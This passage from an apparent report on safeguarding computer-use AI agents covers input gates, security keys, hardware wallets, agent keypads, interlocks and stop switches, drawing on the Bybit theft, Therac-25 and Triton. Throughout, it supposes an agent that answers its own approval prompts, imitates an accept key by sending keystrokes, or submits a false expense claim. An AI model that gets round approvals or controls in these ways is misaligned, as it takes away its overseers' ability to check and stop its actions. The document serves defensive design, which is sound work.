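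A restricted target, like the kiosk, removes most of the ways to create a program by typing. If the work needs an ordinary desktop, a low-privilege account prevents the agent from changing the system or opening other people's files. The account should start without saved passwords or open sessions, except those the task requires. Otherwise, an agent with few rights on the computer may still be able to do a lot on the websites where the account is signed in.

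A network filter limits effects that continue after the typing stops. If the agent starts a program by mistake, the filter still restricts that program's traffic an hour later, when the input gate no longer has anything to block. The filter should run outside the target, where such a program cannot switch it off. On the control computer, a similar filter could allow traffic only to the model's developer. It would not restrict connectors that run on the developer's servers, so the owner has to turn those off separately.

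Chen and colleagues also include rollback among the controls for computer-use agents. If the target is a virtual machine, its owner can save its state before each job and restore it afterwards, which removes any leftover programs and changed settings. Restoring the machine does not undo an email that the agent has already sent or a claim that the expenses system has already paid.

The device and these other limits can compensate for one another's failures. If malicious code takes control of the target's operating system, the account's restrictions no longer hold, but the gate can still block forbidden keys and the outside filter can still block unapproved addresses. If someone finds a flaw in the gate, the account's restrictions and the filter still apply. None of them would stop the agent from entering a false claim for $180 in the right form, on the right website, under an account that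 is allowed to submit it.

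## Physical approval, interlocks and stop switches

A person who read the $180 claim before it was submitted might notice that it was false. Agent products often get approval through an on-screen prompt, which an agent with a keyboard and mouse may be able to answer itself. But an approval can require a physical act that the agent cannot perform, such as touching a sensor or turning a key.

### The touch on a security key

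A security key is a small device that helps prove to a website who is signing in. Many follow standards from the FIDO Alliance, an industry body. A typical sign-in works like this:

1. The website sends the browser a random number.
2. The browser passes it to the security key, along with the site's identity.
3. The security key waits until someone touches it.
4. It signs the reply with a secret that never leaves the device, and the reply records that someone was present.
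5. The website checks the signature.

The touch sensor connects to the security key's own processor. Software on the computer can request a signature, but neither it nor an agent's USB keyboard can produce the touch. In a 2024 discussion of the web standard for these devices, Waite quotes a passage that requires the presence test at sign-in.

Some sites also require a PIN. The current standard from the FIDO Alliance (2026) lets the computer collect the PIN for the security key, so someone usually types it on the ordinary keyboard. An agent that knew the PIN could type it too, so the touch may be harder than the PIN for an agent with a keyboard to pass. The PIN is meant to be the stronger test because, as Corbado's *User Presence* explains, a touch does not establish who the person is.

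A touch is also evidence of presence only at that moment. The security company StrongKey describes a proposed setting that would keep one presence check valid for a number of seconds, and warns that the user may have left by the time of the transaction. *User Presence (UP) checks and NFC* (My1, 2025) tested how several security keys handle repeated use of one check. In the same discussion, John Bradley, an editor of the FIDO standard, wrote that an early version of the standard had been unclear about such repeated use. The problem arose mostly on Windows, where people left their keys on wireless readers. Placing a key on such a reader can replace a touch, so leaving it there may make it seem that somebody is present when nobody is.

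If the expenses system asks the user to touch a security key only at sign-in, the agent can use the open session for the rest of the day. Requiring a touch for every claim would involve a person each time. But most security keys have no display, so the person would still have to trust the computer's screen to show what they were approving.

### Confirmation on a hardware wallet

A hardware wallet is a small device that stores the secret keys controlling someone's cryptocurrency. The computer prepares a payment and sends it to the wallet, which shows the recipient and amount on its own screen. The wallet signs the payment only after the person confirms it on the device.

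Malicious software on the computer can change a payment before it reaches a hardware wallet, but the wallet's screen then shows the changed version. Dhar and colleagues concluded from their work on ProtectIOn that a system must protect both what the user sees and what the user enters. The wallet protects both without relying on the computer's screen or keyboard, provided its own screen shows the transaction in a form the person can check.

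### Keypads for directing agents

In July 2026, OpenAI launched a $230 keypad for people who use its coding agent Codex. *Codex Micro* (2026) lists keys for accepting and rejecting an agent's requests, and lights that show what each agent is doing. The keypad connects by USB-C or Bluetooth. Whether a press of the accept key is evidence that a person is present depends on how the press reaches the computer and on what else can give the same approval.

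The most detailed public evidence concerns the Creator Micro 2, a similar keypad from Work Louder, the company that built the Codex Micro with OpenAI. *Codex Micro* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the two share a chassis. Some owners found that Codex features did not fully work on the Creator Micro 2, so it may not behave exactly like OpenAI's keypad. One owner's report, *Creator Micro 2 STILL not activating Codex native controls on macOS*, includes a log in which the Mac lists the device under the standard HID codes for a keyboard. Another, *Creator Micro 2 Codex compatibility needs clarification and graceful fallback*, describes a second channel that the ChatGPT app uses to set the keypad's lights and request its status.

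There appears to be no public description of which channel the accept key uses. If the key sends ordinary keystrokes, an agent's USB keyboard can send the same ones. If the key uses the second channel, a device that presents itself only as a standard keyboard and mouse cannot imitate it.

The keypad is optional. People without one approve Codex's requests on the screen, so an approval does not prove that anyone pressed the keypad. Starting a new thread and dictation have their own keys on the keypad, but OpenAI also provides ordinary keyboard shortcuts for both. OpenAI bars Codex from operating its own window, which should prevent it from approving its own requests there. That rule would not apply to a different agent typing through a USB device.

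VibeKeys Pro, a competing keypad, has an accept key and a key labelled YOLO that tells a coding agent to stop asking for permission. According to VibeKeys, the computer recognises the keypad as a USB keyboard, and the YOLO key sends Shift+Tab, a combination that any emulated keyboard can also send.

Input can arrive when nobody has pressed anything. An owner of a Creator Micro 2 keypad reported on Work Louder's feedback board that it kept a Windows computer awake whenever Codex was running. Codex appeared to request the keypad's status about once a minute, and each reply reset the timer Windows uses to measure user inactivity. A security check based on that timer would have treated the user as present even after they had left.

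The Codex Micro also has no screen to show what a press will approve. Vaughan explains that a key glows peach when an agent needs input, so a person could see the light and press accept without reading the request. Axios' *OpenAI launches a keypad for AI agents* (2026) raises the concern that the button made it easy to approve something by accident. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants developers to stop typing commands and start using a joystick* reports that users can also remap the keys in the Codex software, so what a press does depends on a setting on the computer.

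### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. In a public notice five days later, the FBI gave that figure and attributed the theft to North Korea. The money was in a wallet that required several people to approve each transfer, and the attackers got those approvals from the real signers.

Bybit managed the wallet through a website run by another company, Safe. Sygnia, a security company that investigated for Bybit, found that the attackers had altered code on Safe's site so that it changed transactions from Bybit's wallet during signing. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, wrote that all the signers saw the correct address on the screen. But the message they signed changed the program that controlled the wallet, which gave the attackers control of the money.

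Zhou said he had signed with a Ledger hardware wallet. The device required physical confirmation but did not present this complicated transaction in a form he could readily check. The industry calls this blind signing. The devices signed what the computer sent them, and the signers relied on the website to explain it, so the attackers did not need to break into the devices.

Requiring several signers gave Bybit less protection than it seemed to. If three people each miss a false transaction 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. Bybit's signers were looking at the same false information, so their mistakes were not independent.

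The theft shows that people can be present, use separate hardware and still approve something they did not intend. It involved no AI agent, so it is not evidence of how agents behave, but an agent's owner faces the same risk if the only description of an action comes from the agent or from a computer the agent may have altered.

### An approval button on the input gate

An input gate could have its own approval button. Suppose it lets the agent fill in the expenses form but holds the click on "Submit". A person reads the form on the desktop's monitor, then presses the button on the gate to release the click. The agent can see the form but cannot press the button.

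Each press should release one click and then expire, for the same reason that a touch on a security key should count only once. While the gate waits for a press, it must block the agent's other input. Otherwise the agent could change the amount after the person has read it.

The owner also has to decide how often to require approval. If the agent files five claims a day and each takes 60 key presses, approving every key press would take 300 approvals a day, most of them for single characters that mean little on their own. Approving each submission would take only five, and the person could compare each claim with its receipt.

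Malicious software that controlled the target could still show a claim for $18 and submit one for $180. In a safer design, the expenses system would send the claim it received to a separate device that the agent cannot access, such as the approver's phone, and pay only after the approver confirms there. This check would work equally well for an agent running on the desktop, so it does not require an input gate.

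### Therac-25

An interlock is a mechanism that prevents an action unless some condition holds, such as the one that stops a microwave oven from running with its door open. Unlike approval, it does not depend on someone's attention.

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, several of them fatal. The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. If that beam ran without the target in place, the patient received a huge dose.

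At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The machine was still setting its magnets, which took about eight seconds, and part of the software missed the correction. The machine stopped and displayed an unexplained error message and a reading that showed too small a dose. The operator pressed P, for "proceed", and the machine fired again. The operator could not tell that the patient was in pain because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

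Pressing the P key was a form of approval by keyboard, and operators had learned from experience to press it freely. A therapist at another clinic reported that about 40 minor dose faults occurred on some days.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained a similar software fault. It also had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which the manufacturer did not fully carry over to the Therac-25. When students at a Chicago centre triggered the fault on a Therac-20, the machine blew a fuse and nobody received an overdose.

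The comparison is good evidence for using checks that do not depend on the software they check. The Therac-20's hardware worked even though nobody knew about the fault, because it responded to the machine's physical state. Similarly, a gate that passes only digits blocks letters whatever an AI agent's reason for sending them.

The Therac-20 evidence does not cover every limit an owner might want. The machine's interlocks tested simple physical conditions, not whether an expense claim was honest, and no one was trying to get around them. People also treated the blown fuses as a nuisance, so the underlying fault stayed hidden for years. Someone should therefore investigate when an input gate repeatedly blocks an agent's requests.

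### Triton

Many industrial plants have safety controllers that shut down equipment when temperature or pressure becomes dangerous. They are separate from the ordinary control system so that a failure in one does not disable the other. In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton to reprogram such controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

FireEye, the security company that investigated, reported that the attackers had gained remote access to a workstation used to program the controllers. Some controllers detected an inconsistency and went into a safe state, which shut the plant down and led to the attack's discovery.

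The controllers, made by Schneider Electric, had a physical key switch with separate positions for running and programming. Schneider advises owners not to leave the key in the programming position during normal operation, but someone at this plant had done so. This removed the need to turn the key, which a remote attacker could not have done.

Turning the key back might not have been enough. According to the US government's analysis of the malware, once its code was in a controller's memory, it could accept further commands whatever the key's position. The controller's software used the key's position to determine which changes to allow, but turning the key did not disconnect anything.

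The attackers in this case were people with time and specialist knowledge, so it is weak evidence of what an AI agent would attempt, but it is more useful as evidence about physical controls. An input gate with a key for changing its rules would have the same weakness if its owner left the key in the unlocked position. A spring could return the key to the locked position, and the gate could block all input from the agent while its rules were open to change. A switch that cuts the electrical line needed to rewrite the gate's memory would give stronger protection than one whose position is only read by the gate's software.

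### Limits in the Model Hardware Standard

AI agents are starting to operate machines like these directly. In August 2026, Anthropic opened a preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a specification that lets agents control laboratory and factory equipment through a software driver. The driver produces a file for the agent that lists what a device can do and which safety limits "will be enforced". The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives a robot arm's speed and angles as examples.

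Anthropic's announcement does not specify whether the driver, the machine's own controller or a separate circuit enforces these limits. If only the driver does, the limits hold only as long as the agent cannot change or bypass that software. A separate circuit could still stop a robot arm if the driver failed. Anthropic says Claude's understanding of the physical world still requires expert oversight.

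### What a stop switch stops

The simplest stop switch for a separate input device disconnects it from the target. The agent can then send no more keystrokes or clicks, but programs it has already started continue to run. Other switches stop different things:

| Action | What it ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting the input device | The agent's typing and clicking | Programs on the target and the agent's other connections |
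| Disconnecting the target from the network | The target's downloads and uploads | Programs on the target and jobs already sent to other systems |
| Turning off the target | All programs running on it | Jobs on other systems, and programs set to start when the target restarts |
| Turning off the control computer | Agent software running there | Programs on the target and any agent sessions in the cloud |

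An owner who suspects that an agent has started a harmful program may need to disconnect both the input device and the target's network. Turning off the target stops more activity but can interrupt a file transfer or software update. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, makes a similar distinction between cutting power immediately and bringing a machine to a controlled halt before cutting power.

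When someone presses a stop button built into an input gate, the gate should send a final report that releases every key and mouse button. If it just stopped sending reports while the agent was pressing Delete, the target would treat the key as still down and could go on deleting text. The gate should also discard any input it was holding, so that old clicks don't reach the target when someone turns the gate back on.

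A stop button is also limited by its user's reaction time. If a person takes two seconds to notice a problem and press the button, an agent typing ten keys a second will get 20 key presses through. At 50 characters a second, which an ordinary USB connection can carry, the agent could type a 100-character command. A rate limit therefore makes a stop button more useful, except against a single harmful click.

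Some machines run only while their operator holds down a switch or pedal. An input gate could similarly pass the agent's input only while someone pressed a pedal, so the agent would stop whenever that person left. But the pedal wouldn't detect whether the person was watching the screen, and someone tired of pressing it could put a weight on it.
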